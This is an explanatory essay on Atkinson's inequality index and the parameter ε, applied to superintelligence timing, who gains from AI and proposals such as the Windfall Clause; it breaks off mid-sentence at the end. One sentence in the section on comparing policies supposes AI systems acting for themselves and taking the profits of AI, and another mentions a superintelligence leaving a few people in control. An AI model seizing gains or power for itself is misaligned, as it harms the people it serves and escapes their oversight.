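# Atkinson's inequality aversion and the distribution of AI's gains and power

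## How Atkinson measures inequality

The British economist Anthony Atkinson (1944–2017) introduced the Atkinson index in his 1970 paper *On the Measurement of Inequality*. The index is the share of its total income that a society could give up and be no worse off, if it divided the rest equally. A value of 0.3 means that 70 percent of the present income, divided equally, would be as good as all of it divided as it is now.

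What counts as "exactly as good" depends on who is judging, so anyone who uses Atkinson's index has to choose a number for the degree of inequality aversion, written ε (epsilon). This number sets how much more a gain counts when it goes to someone poorer. Economists mostly apply the index to incomes, but it also works for other things that people have in unequal amounts. AI researchers have used a similar parameter to weigh one person's power against another's.

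### The value judgments inside a measure

The most common inequality statistic is the Gini coefficient, which the Italian statistician Corrado Gini devised in 1914. For n people with mean income μ, it is the sum of the income gaps between every pair of people, divided by n²μ. It is zero when everyone has the same income and approaches one when a single person in a large population has all the income.

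A society of three people with incomes of 10, 40 and 100 has a mean income of 50 and a Gini coefficient of 0.4. If the incomes were 20, 20 and 110, the mean and the Gini coefficient would be the same, but the poorest person would have twice as much, the middle person half as much and the richest a little more. Some people would prefer the first society and others the second. A statistician who reports 0.4 for both treats them as equally unequal, usually without having considered whether they are.

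The tie comes from weights in the Gini formula that few users mention. Creedy (2021) explains in *Comparing Income Distributions Using Atkinson's Measure of Inequality* that the coefficient corresponds to a weighted sum of incomes in which the weights depend on rank. For three people, the weights are 5 for the poorest, 3 for the middle person and 1 for the richest, whether the poorest has 10 or 39. Every other index has its own weights, which is why Brandolini, Jenkins and Micklewright (2018), in *Anthony Barnes Atkinson*, credit Atkinson with showing that no purely statistical index of inequality exists.

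To fix this, Atkinson started from the weights. A social welfare function turns the situation of everyone in a society into one number, so that a judge can rank whole distributions. Creedy points out that, despite the function's name, this number expresses the judge's evaluation and need not be a total of people's happiness. Atkinson used functions that give each income y a value u(y) and add the values up. He assumed that u rises with income but flattens out, so that an extra unit of income adds less when it goes to someone with a higher income.

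Any function of that shape satisfies the Pigou–Dalton principle, which holds that a transfer from a better-off to a worse-off person is an improvement if it does not reverse their order. Dalton (1920), building on the work of the economist Arthur Pigou, set it out in *The Measurement of the Inequality of Incomes* as a test for inequality measures. Some standard statistics fail the test. Schwartz and Winship, in *The Welfare Approach to Measuring Inequality*, give the example of nine people with $1 each and one with $1 million. If the millionaire gives half the fortune to one of the others, the standard deviation of the logarithm of income, once a popular measure, rises from 1.80 to 2.28. Not everyone accepts the principle in every case. Creedy notes that a transfer from the richest person to the second richest leaves the two of them together further ahead of the rest, which some judges may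 not see as a move toward equality.

### When inequality-averse judges agree

The Pigou–Dalton principle is sometimes enough to rank two distributions, and the Lorenz curve shows when it is. The curve plots the share of total income that goes to the poorest 10 percent of people, the poorest 20 percent, and so on. With perfect equality it is a straight diagonal, and inequality makes it sag. In the society with incomes of 10, 40 and 100, the poorest third has 6.7 percent of the income and the poorest two thirds have 33.3 percent. If the richest person gives 10 to the middle person, the incomes become 10, 50 and 90, and the shares become 6.7 and 40 percent. The new curve is never below the old one and is above it in places.

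Atkinson proved that this picture carries a lot of information. Suppose two distributions have the same mean and their Lorenz curves do not cross. Then, as Aaberge, Bourguignon and colleagues (2017) recount in *Tony Atkinson and His Legacy*, a series of Pigou–Dalton transfers leads from the lower curve to the upper one, and every social welfare function of Atkinson's kind ranks the upper one higher. A judge who is mildly averse to inequality and a judge who cares almost only about the poorest will agree, so nobody has to choose a value of ε. (When the means differ, the curves still rank the two distributions by inequality, for anyone who thinks only shares matter, but they no longer settle which is better overall.)

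Atkinson showed that when two Lorenz curves cross, one can always find two measures that are consistent with the Pigou–Dalton principle but rank the distributions in opposite orders. The curves cross, for example, for societies with incomes of 20, 20 and 110 and of 10, 40 and 100. The poorest person has 13.3 percent of total income in the first society and 6.7 percent in the second, but the poorest two together have 26.7 percent in the first and 33.3 percent in the second. Curves usually cross in practice too. Schwartz and Winship compared 12 countries using income data from around 1950 and found that the curves crossed in 50 of the 66 possible pairs. To rank the two countries in any of those 50 pairs, the judge has to choose a particular function.

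### The equally distributed equivalent

Dalton had already proposed measuring inequality by the damage it does, which he called "the resulting loss of potential economic welfare." He divided the welfare that a society would get from an equal distribution by the welfare it gets from the actual one. Hauser (2023) writes in *Welfare, state, and values* that economists then neglected the approach for almost five decades. One difficulty with Dalton's ratio is that it depends on where the welfare scale has its zero. Adding the same constant to everyone's welfare changes the ratio, even though the judge would still rank the distributions in the same order.

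Atkinson avoided this by measuring the loss in income. He defined the equally distributed equivalent (EDE) as the income that, if everyone had it, would leave society as well off as the actual unequal distribution does. The French economist Serge-Christophe Kolm had published similar ideas in 1969, but Aaberge and colleagues write that Atkinson learned of them only after a journal had accepted his paper.

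To get a formula, one more condition is needed. Atkinson required that measured inequality stay the same when every income is multiplied by the same number. Among functions that add up individual values, only one family meets the requirement: u(y) = y^(1−ε)/(1−ε), with the logarithm of y taking its place at ε = 1. Under it, an extra unit of income for a person with income y has a value proportional to y^(−ε). Setting u(EDE) equal to the average of the u(y) and solving gives

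EDE = [(1/n) Σ y^(1−ε)]^(1/(1−ε))

This is a generalized mean: raise each income to a power, take the average, then undo the power. At ε = 1 it becomes the geometric mean, the nth root of all the incomes multiplied together. The Atkinson index is then

A = 1 − EDE/mean

For the society of 10, 40 and 100 at ε = 2, the power is −1, so the calculation runs through reciprocals. They are 0.1, 0.025 and 0.01, their average is 0.045, and the reciprocal of that is 22.2. A judge with ε = 2 would find 22.2 for each person as good as the present distribution with its mean of 50, and the index is 1 − 22.2/50, or 0.56. Other values of ε give other answers:

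| ε | Value of one more unit to the poorest, relative to the richest | EDE | Atkinson index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 42.2 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 10 | 34.2 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 100 | 22.2 | 0.56 |
| rising without limit | rising without limit | approaches 10 | approaches 0.80 |

When ε = 0, only total income matters. As ε increases without limit, the EDE approaches the income of the poorest person, and other people's incomes cease to matter.

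The formula also ranks the two societies that tied on the Gini coefficient. At ε = 0.5, the society of 20, 20 and 110 has an EDE of 42.0, slightly worse than the other society's 42.2. It ranks higher at ε = 1, with 35.3 against 34.2, and is well ahead at ε = 2, with 27.5 against 22.2. The order switches near ε = 0.65.

### More inequality and more welfare at once

The index and the EDE measure different things, so both can rise at once. Suppose the richest person's income doubles from 100 to 200 and nobody else's changes. At ε = 1, the index rises from 0.32 to 0.48, which means more inequality. The EDE also rises, from 34.2 to 43.1, which means the society is better off by the same judge's standard. Both rise because the EDE equals the mean multiplied by (1 − A), and the mean grew by more than enough to offset the rise in A.

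For any finite ε, every function in Atkinson's family counts a gain for one person, however rich, as an improvement if nobody else loses. Creedy observes that some judges would object to a gain that only the richest person enjoys. They can't express that objection by choosing a higher ε and would need a different kind of function.

A small gain in one person's income lowers the index if that income is below a certain dividing line and raises it if the income is above, and the line shifts with ε. In the society of 10, 40 and 100, the line is at the mean, 50, when ε = 1, but at about 33 when ε = 2. A small raise for the middle person therefore reduces measured inequality when ε = 1 but increases it when ε = 2, because the index then depends mainly on the gap between the middle and the bottom. Creedy (2019), in *The Atkinson Inequality Measure and Inequality Aversion*, gives a similar example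 with eight people, in which raising the third-lowest income from 20 to 25 lowers the index for values of ε up to 3.9 and raises it for higher values. He advises calculating the index for a range of ε values before calling a tax reform progressive.

### The ceiling above ε = 1

One person's gains can raise the EDE without limit only if ε is at most 1. When ε is greater than 1, the power 1 − ε is negative, so y^(1−ε) shrinks toward zero as y grows. As the richest person's income rises, their term in the sum approaches zero while the other terms stay the same, and the EDE approaches a fixed number. At ε = 2, the sum of reciprocals can fall from 0.135 toward 0.125 but no further, so the EDE cannot rise above 3/0.125 = 24, however large the richest person's income becomes.

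When ε is below 1 the power is positive, the richest person's term grows without limit, and the EDE grows with it. At ε = 1 the geometric mean has no upper limit either. The table shows the EDE as the richest person's income rises while the other two stay at 10 and 40:

| Richest person's income | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 1.5 | ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 42.2 | 34.2 | 27.3 | 22.2 |
| 1,000 | 187.8 | 73.7 | 35.2 | 23.8 |
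| 1,000,000 | about 113,000 | 736.8 | 39.8 | just under 24 |
| No limit | no ceiling | no ceiling | 40 | 24 |

At ε = 2, giving the poorest person two more units would raise the EDE to 25.4, which is higher than any gain to the richest person could raise it. Whenever ε is above 1, there is a limit to how far gains to any part of the population can raise the EDE as long as someone is left out.

In practice, the boundary at ε = 1 is less sharp than it looks in the algebra. At ε = 1.1 the ceiling is about 1,126, far above any income in this society, so it would rarely matter. At ε = 1 there is no ceiling, but in a society of three the richest person's income has to grow eightfold to double the EDE, and in a society of 100 it has to grow by a factor of 2^100, a number with 31 digits.

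Dalton thought it realistic that the welfare a person gets from income should approach a finite maximum. He rejected the logarithm because it rises too fast at high incomes, and suggested c − 1/x instead, where x is income and c is a constant. This is the ε = 2 case. His argument was about how money benefits the person who has it, so someone who favors the poor for other reasons would need a separate argument for the maximum.

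### Relative and absolute aversion

Atkinson's condition that multiplying all incomes by the same factor leaves inequality unchanged is itself a value judgment, and it makes his index a relative measure. An absolute measure stays the same when everyone receives the same additional sum. *Gini vs. Dalton* (Brandolini 2015) illustrates the disagreement with two pay disputes. After the strikes of May 1968 in France, a settlement raised all payrolls by 13 percent. In Kolm's telling, laborers on 80 pounds a month got 10 more and executives on 800 got 100 more, and the radicals, who were thinking in absolute terms, felt cheated. British Navy sailors were thinking in relative terms in 1931 when they opposed a pay cut of a shilling a day because it took a larger share of their pay than of the officers'.

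Economists who want the absolute version use what they call the Kolm–Pollak form, after Kolm and the American economist Robert Pollak. It replaces powers with exponentials:

EDE = −(1/κ) ln[(1/n) Σ e^(−κy)]

Here κ (kappa) is the degree of absolute inequality aversion, and the index is the mean minus the EDE, so it is an amount of income rather than a share. With κ = 0.05, the society with incomes of 10, 40 and 100 has an EDE of 27.8 and an index of 22.2. If everyone gets 100 more, the index stays at 22.2, while Atkinson's index at ε = 1 falls from 0.32 to 0.03. If all incomes double instead, Atkinson's index stays at 0.32 and the Kolm–Pollak index rises to 59.0.

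κ depends on the unit of income, so switching from dollars to cents means dividing it by 100, whereas ε has no unit. The exponential form also has a ceiling at every positive κ. In the example, the ceiling is 27.9, barely above the present EDE.

### How ε changes the ranking of countries

Atkinson tried his index on international data, and Creedy reports that the ranking of countries in his table varied substantially as ε increased. Schwartz and Winship did the calculation for their 12 countries, using income shares that the economist Simon Kuznets had compiled. Six of them show the pattern:

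| Country, around 1950 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great Britain | 0.122 | 0.224 | 0.384 |
| United States | 0.130 | 0.242 | 0.420 |
| Italy | 0.138 | 0.242 | 0.380 |
| Sweden | 0.156 | 0.303 | 0.540 |
| India | 0.188 | 0.295 | 0.397 |
| Mexico | 0.251 | 0.401 | 0.550 |

Mexico is the most unequal of the 12 in every column. But Sweden drops from sixth most equal at ε = 0.5 to eleventh at ε = 2, while India climbs from a tie for tenth to third. In India the top 5 percent of people received 33.5 percent of all income, compared with 20.1 percent in Sweden, but the poorest fifth received 7.8 percent, compared with 3.2 percent in Sweden. The rankings change because a higher ε gives more weight to the difference at the bottom and less to the difference at the top.

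These figures are rough because the data divide each country into only seven income groups, and the calculation treats everyone within a group as having the same income. This hides differences among the very poor, which matter most when ε is high. The ranking still clearly reverses as ε rises. Schwartz and Winship found that India and the United States of 1950 are equally unequal at an ε of about 1.75, with the United States more equal below that value and India more equal above it.

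## Why the worse-off might count for more, and by how much

Because rankings can depend on ε, a judge needs a reason for choosing one value over another. People give two different reasons for a positive ε. They are easy to confuse because both lead to the same formula for income.

One reason the worse-off might count for more is that money does less for people who already have a lot of it, which economists call diminishing marginal utility. A utilitarian, who wants the largest total wellbeing regardless of who gets it, would favor poorer people for this reason alone. Layard and Oparina (2026), in *What is the public's social welfare function?*, note that economists usually attribute the curve in a welfare function for incomes to diminishing marginal utility rather than to an aversion to inequality.

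The other reason is prioritarianism, the view that a benefit of a given size matters more the worse off the person who receives it is. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) illustrates this in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* with a hundred-dollar bill. A poor person would usually get more out of it than a rich one. But suppose the rich person has run out of cash and needs a taxi home, so both would benefit equally. A utilitarian would have no preference, while a prioritarian would still give the bill to the poor person.

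Both reasons can operate at once. Suppose that a person with income y has wellbeing y^(1−c), where c is between 0 and 1, and that a judge has an aversion α to inequality in wellbeing. The judge then adds up incomes raised to the power (1−c)(1−α), which means that

ε = 1 − (1−c)(1−α)

If c is 0.5 and α is 0.48, ε is 0.74. An extra dollar then counts about 5.5 times as much for one person as for someone with ten times their income, because it does about 3.2 times as much good and each unit of good counts 1.7 times as much.

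A utilitarian with c = 0.74 and α = 0 would also arrive at 0.74 and agree with this judge about every tax. The two would disagree about benefits that aren't money, such as an extra year of healthy life, because only the prioritarian would care how well off the recipient already was.

### Equality or priority

A preference for helping the worse-off can come from two views. In *Equality or Priority?* (1995), the philosopher Derek Parfit starts with a case from Thomas Nagel. A parent has one healthy, happy child and another with a painful handicap. The family can move to a city, where the second child could get special treatment, or to a suburb, where the first would flourish. The first child would gain substantially more from the suburb than the second would from the city, but Nagel thought it more urgent to help the second.

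An egalitarian might agree with Nagel because the city would narrow the gap between the children. A prioritarian would agree because the second child is badly off, and would give that child's gain the same weight even if the child had no sibling.

Parfit's main argument against the first view is the levelling-down objection. If inequality is bad in itself, then making the better-off worse off is an improvement in one respect, even if it helps nobody. In the society with incomes of 10, 40 and 100, for example, cutting everyone to 10 would reduce the Atkinson index at ε = 1 from 0.32 to zero. A government that aimed to minimize the index would have to approve the cut, while one that aimed to maximize the EDE would reject it, because the EDE would fall from 34.2 to 10. At any finite ε, the EDE falls whenever one person loses and nobody gains.

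Larry Temkin argues in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection* that egalitarians can resist the objection. Egalitarians who also value wellbeing can say that levelling down is better in one way but much worse overall. The EDE suits them too, since it is average income reduced to account for inequality.

Another possible reply is that levelling down does help the people at the bottom, because being worse off than others is bad for them. Parfit rejects this in *Another Defence of the Priority View* (2012). He writes that before anyone had crossed the Atlantic, it was not bad for people in Europe if people they had never heard of in America were better off.

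### Okun's leaky bucket

In 1975 the American economist Arthur Okun proposed a way for people to find out how much weight they give to the worse-off. He asked readers to imagine one family with $45,000 a year and four with $5,000 each. A tax would take $4,000 from the rich family to give $1,000 to each of the others. Okun compared this to carrying money in a leaky bucket, because some would be lost to administration and some because taxes and transfers weaken the incentive to work. He then asked readers how large a leak they would accept.

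Okun's own limit was 60 percent, which would leave $400 for each poor family. Gaspar, Mauro and Poghosyan (2017), in *Lessons from the Old Masters on Assessing Equity and Efficiency*, calculate that this answer implies an ε of about 0.43. For a small transfer from someone with R times the recipient's income, the largest acceptable loss is 1 − R^(−ε):

| ε | Giver has twice the recipient's income | Giver has ten times the recipient's income |
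|---|---|---|
| 0.48 | 28% | 67% |
| 0.74 | 40% | 82% |
| 1 | 50% | 90% |
| 2 | 75% | 99% |

A judge with ε = 2 would take $100 from a person with ten times another's income even if just over $1 reached the poorer person. Anyone who finds that absurd has a reason to choose a lower ε.

### What surveys find

Layard and Oparina asked the British public directly, and asked about wellbeing instead of money. In August 2025 the polling company YouGov surveyed 2,068 UK adults for them. The respondents rated their own life satisfaction from 0 to 10 and then judged how important it is to help someone else move up one point, depending on where that person starts. The survey fixed the value of moving from 2 to 3 at 100, and respondents set a dial between 0 and 100 for each higher step. The median answers fell steadily:

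| Step | 2→3 | 3→4 | 4→5 | 5→6 | 6→7 | 7→8 | 8→9 | 9→10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median value | 100 (fixed) | 83 | 80 | 72 | 69 | 60 | 50 | 49 |

These answers correspond to an α of 0.48, so the public's welfare function is roughly the sum of the square roots of people's life satisfaction. The estimate is 0.39 if the calculation includes the fixed first step and 0.62 if it uses means instead of medians.

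The larger problem is that many people found the task confusing. α was −0.10 among the 21 percent who said the questions made no sense at all, and 0.61 among the 27 percent who said they made complete sense. People who struggled tended to give every step the same value. Layard and Oparina conclude that 0.48 may understate the public's aversion to inequality. That is plausible, but the people who understood the task were also better educated on average, so their views may differ for other reasons.

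Estimates for income vary far more. Researchers usually find values between 0.1 and 0.5 when they ask whether people would approve of taking money from a richer person and giving part of it to a poorer one. They find values from 1 to over 3 when they ask people to choose between whole societies, one richer on average and the other more equal.

The same people can give both low and high values of ε. Gaspar and colleagues describe a survey in which Jukka Pirttilä and Roope Uusitalo asked 3,000 Finnish adults about a transfer from the top tenth of earners to the bottom tenth. Fewer than 30 percent supported it when half the money would be lost, which puts the median ε below 0.5. Yet most of the same sample chose the least unequal of several imaginary societies, which implies a median of 3 or more. At an income ratio of about four to one, someone with ε = 0.5 should accept losing up to half of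 the transfer, while someone with ε = 3 should accept losing up to 98 percent.

More than 20 percent of respondents who were told that 98.5 percent of the transfer would leak away still supported it. This suggests that many people were voting for or against redistribution in general and paid little attention to the size of the leak.

Survey estimates vary too widely to supply a single number, and those for income fall on both sides of ε = 1, above which there is a limit to how much value gains to the rich can add. But some decisions can be made without a precise number. Layard and Oparina compare a policy that moves 1,000 people from 2 to 3 on the life satisfaction scale with one that moves 1,500 people from 8 to 9. The first is better for any α above about 0.29, and all their estimates for the whole sample are higher than that. Even a perfect survey would only measure what people believe,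 and Layard and Oparina call the choice of α an ethical question with no scientific answer.

### Bostrom's case for an earlier superintelligence

Bostrom applies priority for the worse-off to a decision with far higher stakes, when to launch superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than any human. He counts only the interests of people now alive. In his simplest model, they have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence and about 1,400 with it if they survive the launch, because new medicine would keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching immediately then raises life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97 percent. In his later models, people can wait while safety research reduces the risk, but some die in the meantime.

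Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once researchers can study the finished system, so he favors moving quickly and pausing briefly at the end. In the benchmark model of *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a month of pause is worth more early than late, but this can reverse if stronger models make safety research more productive, as Bostrom expects.

Bostrom's argument from priority runs as follows:

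1. Old and sick people are more likely to die before a late launch, so waiting costs them more.
2. Poor and miserable people give up less if the launch kills them and gain more if it succeeds.
3. An earlier date is therefore better for all these people than it is for those who are young, healthy and comfortable.
4. The people who would do better with an earlier date are also worse off.
5. Benefits to worse-off people count for more, so the best date for everyone together is earlier than a utilitarian would choose.

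Age can make a large difference to the best launch time. In Bostrom's basic timing model, it is best to launch once the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r), where m₀ is the yearly death rate before launch, m₁ is the rate after a successful launch and r is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. Bostrom uses the average death rate of the whole population, but the formula also works for individuals. Suppose the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year. Someone with 40 years left would do best to wait about nine years, until the risk is 19 percent, while someone with 10 years left would do best to wait about four months and accept a risk of 48 percent.

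Bostrom also considers whether the younger populations of poor countries weaken the argument. He finds that people there still have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, though the difference is much smaller than the gap in life expectancy at birth.

The premise that badly-off people have less to lose holds if the worst that can happen is death. But if a superintelligence instead left a few people in permanent control of everyone else, the poor could lose a great deal. Bostrom's analysis leaves out the question of who would benefit most from AI.

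### Who counts as worse off

The step from "old" to "worse off" depends on how lifespan enters into a person's fortunes. Bostrom considers four possibilities:

| What makes someone worse off | Who gets more weight | Effect on the launch date |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer years remaining | The old and the sick | Earlier |
| Fewer years already lived | The young | Later |
| A shorter total lifespan | In rich countries, mostly older people | Earlier in rich countries, unclear in poor ones |
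| Not reaching a "full cup" of about 70 years | The young | Significantly later |

Bostrom rejects the view that only years already lived matter. He considers a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30 unless they get a treatment that would let them live to 50, with only one dose available. The 10-year-old does not seem to have a stronger claim just because he has lived less so far. Bostrom finds it more plausible to count total lifespan, which treats the two equally. In rich countries, this measure favors people around 80, because today's children can expect decades of medical progress.

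On the "full cup" view, dying before about 70 is a misfortune, but living far beyond that age adds little. The old therefore have almost nothing to gain or lose in years of life, while the young could miss out on a normal life if the launch of superintelligence goes wrong. Bostrom thinks the view appeals to people because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He cites a study of hospital patients over 80, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life for excellent health.

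That is good evidence that old people value their lives, but it does not show that someone who dies at 85 is as badly off as someone who dies at 25. A prioritarian could accept that later years are valuable and still give extra weight to the young because they would be worse off if they died now.

### What the critics say

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom objects most of all that Bostrom's model counts only people now alive, a restriction that greatly affects the answer. Bostrom notes that the risk in his model can also stand for the share of the population that dies at launch. The model therefore treats a 50 percent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of half of humanity, even though there would be future generations in the second case. If future generations count, extinction is far worse than a delay, and Bostrom argued in 2003 that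 even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely.

Some philosophers argue that we can set possible future people aside because creating happy people is permissible but not required. Elliott Thornley argues in *A non-identity dilemma for person-affecting views* (2024) that every version of this position has implausible implications. Bostrom does not claim that the position is the whole of ethics. He leaves the analysis that includes future generations for later work and says his results alone do not support any particular policy.

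Haggstrom also objects that Bostrom measures people's wellbeing and mostly ignores their preferences. He guesses, without survey data, that the average person would not accept even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. Bostrom discusses people's concern for their families, and argues that old people's wish to protect their grandchildren roughly cancels out young people's wish to save their parents. But many people also care about what happens after everyone they know has died.

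Finally, Haggstrom objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. Requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, so Haggstrom asks for the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population. No choice of α can replace this requirement, because a welfare function measures how well people fare, not whether they agreed to the risk.

### Prospects or outcomes

Bostrom ranks people by how their lives would go without superintelligence and gives extra weight to the prospects of those at the bottom. A prioritarian can instead apply the weights to how people's lives actually turn out, by calculating the weighted value of each possible outcome and then averaging those values according to how likely each outcome is.

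The two methods can disagree even when everyone is in the same position. Suppose everyone can either have a wellbeing of 4.5 for certain or take a gamble with an even chance that all get 1 or all get 9. The gamble gives each person 5 on average. With square roots, a judge who weights prospects compares √5, or 2.24, with √4.5, or 2.12, and chooses the gamble. A judge who weights outcomes takes the roots before averaging. The average of √1 and √9 is 2, which is less than 2.12, so this judge chooses the certain 4.5.

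Everyone ends up equal whether the gamble succeeds or fails, so an egalitarian has no objection to it. Only a prioritarian who weights outcomes would turn it down. A prioritarian could weight prospects instead, because each person might prefer the gamble and it seems odd to overrule all of them for their own sake. The argument for weighting outcomes is that people have to live with them, and if the gamble fails, everyone is at 1, the level at which prioritarians think losses matter most.

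A launch that might kill everyone is a gamble of the same kind. The table below applies the outcome method to Bostrom's choice between launching now and never launching. It counts only total years of life and assumes that people aged 5, 30 and 75 have 70, 40 and 10 years left without superintelligence and 1,400 with it. Each figure is the highest risk of death for everyone at which launching now is still better:

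| α | Age 5 | Age 30 | Age 75 | Equal numbers of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 97% | 99% | 97% |
| 0.5 | 82% | 91% | 98% | 90% |
| 1 | 52% | 78% | 96% | 71% |
| 2 | 6% | 42% | 88% | 15% |

Weighting prospects would leave each age group's limit at the figure in the first row, whatever the value of α, because taking the square root of two life expectancies doesn't change which is longer. This weighting only changes how much each group's interests count against the others'. Weighting outcomes lowers every limit, the child's most, because dying at 5 is the worst result in the comparison.

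How much this matters depends on α. When α is 0.5, close to what the British survey found for life satisfaction, the combined limit is still 90 percent, because a gain of 1,400 years outweighs almost everything else. When α is 2, the limit is 15 percent. A model that also allowed for waiting would have to include the people who die young during the delay, and a judge who weights outcomes would give them extra weight too.

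## Judging who gains from AI

AI could make a society much richer while most of its members gain nothing. Whether that would be better than a smaller gain that everyone shares depends on ε. To see how, take the society with incomes of 10, 40 and 100 and imagine three futures for it:

- **Concentrated:** the richest person owns the AI and gains 150, and the other two gain nothing.
- **Shared:** AI adds only 30 to total income, and each person gets 10 of it.
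- **Displacement:** AI takes over much of the poorest person's work and halves their income, while the richest person gains 155.

These futures are illustrations, not forecasts. Their equally distributed equivalents are:

| Future | Incomes | EDE at ε = 0.5 | EDE at ε = 1 | EDE at ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 10, 40, 100 | 42.2 | 34.2 | 22.2 |
| Concentrated | 10, 40, 250 | 71.1 | 46.4 | 23.3 |
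| Shared | 20, 50, 110 | 53.9 | 47.9 | 37.9 |
| Displacement | 5, 40, 255 | 66.9 | 37.1 | 13.1 |

The concentrated gain is five times as large as the shared one, and a judge with ε = 0.5 prefers it by a wide margin. Above an ε of about 0.95, the judge prefers the shared gain. An equally shared gain would have to total about 77 at ε = 0.5, 26.5 at ε = 1 and 1.8 at ε = 2 to match the richest person's gain of 150.

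The displacement future ranks above having no AI at ε = 1, even though the poorest person loses half their income. At that value, halving one person's income and doubling another's cancel out, and the richest person's income more than doubles. Having no AI ranks higher once ε passes about 1.1. At ε = 2, the ceiling on gains to the rich means that no profit for the AI's owner, however large, could make up for the poorest person's loss. Survey estimates of ε for income fall on both sides of these thresholds, so they don't settle whether the displacement future is better than having no AI.

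### The Windfall Clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) was an early plan by University of Oxford researchers for sharing an AI windfall, meaning very large profits or income from advanced AI. It proposed that AI firms sign a binding promise to donate part of their profits if those profits ever exceeded about 1 percent of the world's total output. Signing would cost a firm little in expectation, because profits on that scale were unlikely, and it could win goodwill from employees, customers and governments.

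The illustrative schedule works like income tax brackets. A firm would pay nothing on profits up to 0.1 percent of world output, 1 percent on profits between 0.1 and 1 percent, 20 percent on profits between 1 and 10 percent, and 50 percent on anything above that. A firm that earned $5 trillion in a world economy of $268 trillion would pay about $488 billion. Apple, the most profitable technology company in 2018, earned about 0.06 percent of world output that year and would have paid nothing.

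O'Keefe and colleagues gave several distributive reasons for the Clause. Many people think extreme inequality is bad in itself, and an extra dollar does more for a poor person than for a rich one. Inequality can also cause unrest, and a few very rich shareholders could gain lasting political power.

These reasons favor different recipients. If the aim is to do the most good per dollar, the money should go to the poorest people in the world. At ε = 1, a dollar for someone living on $1,000 a year counts 50 times as much as a dollar for someone living on $50,000. Preventing unrest might instead mean giving the money to workers who lost their jobs to AI, many of whom would still be far richer than the world's poor. O'Keefe and colleagues asked whether a fund should divide its money by country or by person, and whether poorer countries should get more, but they left the answers to later negotiations.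 They gave a formula for what firms would pay but no welfare function for deciding who should receive the money.

Later proposals have mostly kept this gap. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) calculates when governments could afford to share the gains from automation, using a universal basic income as its benchmark, but it explicitly does not work out the best transfer or who should get it. In June 2026 the US senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill that would give the public a 50 percent stake in the largest American AI companies. McNeal (2026), in *US senator thinks AI companies should be paying you thousands*, reports that the fund would be worth about $7 trillion and would initially pay everyone in the United States about $1,000 a year. The bill also provides money for housing and other public needs, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies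 unveiled by Sanders* (2026). Legislators would need some view about ε to choose between a larger dividend and more housing for the poor, and a dividend paid only to Americans gives no weight to people elsewhere.

*Growth versus equity in a stochastic multiplicative wealth model* (2026), which isn't about AI, uses Atkinson's welfare function to evaluate a wealth tax that reduces inequality but slows growth. The best tax rate is zero at ε = 0, rises with ε, and falls if the tax does more damage to growth. Two people who disagree about taxing AI could use a similar model to find out whether they disagree about values (the right ε) or about economics (how much the tax would slow growth).

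### Comparing policies by inequality alone

Some economists deliberately avoid choosing ε. In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) compare policies by their effect on the variance of incomes, after dividing each income by the mean. In their model, production needs physical capital as well as thinking, which people or AI can supply. Once AI can do all the essential thinking, machines such as computers and robots become the bottleneck, and the share of income that goes to their owners approaches 100 percent.

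In the long run, a tax on AI software does little, because software's share of income shrinks toward zero. A universal basic income funded by taxes on capital keeps working, and so does universal basic capital, which gives everyone a share of the capital.

Growiec and colleagues impose no social preferences about how much inequality is acceptable, and they leave normative conclusions to future research. Their results can therefore tell a government which policy reduces inequality, but not how much income is worth giving up for the reduction. Judged by variance alone, the concentrated future is worse than having no AI, although nobody in it loses anything:

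| Future | Variance of income relative to the mean | Mean income × (1 − Gini) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.56 | 30.0 |
| Concentrated | 1.14 | 46.7 |
| Shared | 0.39 | 40.0 |
| Displacement | 1.22 | 44.4 |

Growiec and colleagues give a similar example. If foreign owners, or AI systems acting for themselves, take the profits from AI, inequality among a country's people can fall while the country gets poorer. This is another case of the levelling-down problem, and anyone judging the outcome needs something like the EDE to weigh the lower inequality against the lost income.

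They also write that a basic income has no effect on their measure until one asks who pays for it. But an equal payment to everyone, funded from outside, does reduce the measure, because they divide by mean income. In the shared future, such a payment lowers the variance from 0.56 to 0.39. Their claim would be true of an absolute measure.

The last column of the table uses another way to combine the size of an economy with its distribution. *GAGI* (Kandasamy, 2026) proposes an index that multiplies a country's output per person by one minus its Gini coefficient, divides by consumer prices and compares the result with 2010. Governments could calculate it every year from public data. But like the Gini coefficient, it weights people only by income rank, however far apart their incomes are, and it gives the displacement future a higher score than the shared one.

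Kandasamy finds that the index has grown more slowly than output per person in all the G7 countries, and that the gap has widened since 2022. Inflation probably explains most of this, because the output figures are already adjusted for it and the index then divides them by consumer prices as well. Kandasamy defends the second adjustment because households buy different goods from the ones a country produces, and expects its effect to be small compared with that of inequality. But its effect seems to be larger in the US, where the rise in consumer prices between January 2019 and March 2026 lowers the index by about 20 percent, while the rise in the Gini coefficient from 0.400 to 0.418 lowers it by 3 percent.

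### How a socially minded firm would price AI

In *Price of Intelligence*, Lehr and Restrepo (2025) do put explicit welfare weights into a decision about AI. They ask what an AI company should charge if it cares about society as well as profit. Nils Lehr is an economist at the International Monetary Fund. Pascual Restrepo is at Yale University and sits on the Economic Advisory Council of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude.

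Their firm is the only supplier of an AI that can do a certain job. It tries to maximize the sum of three things:
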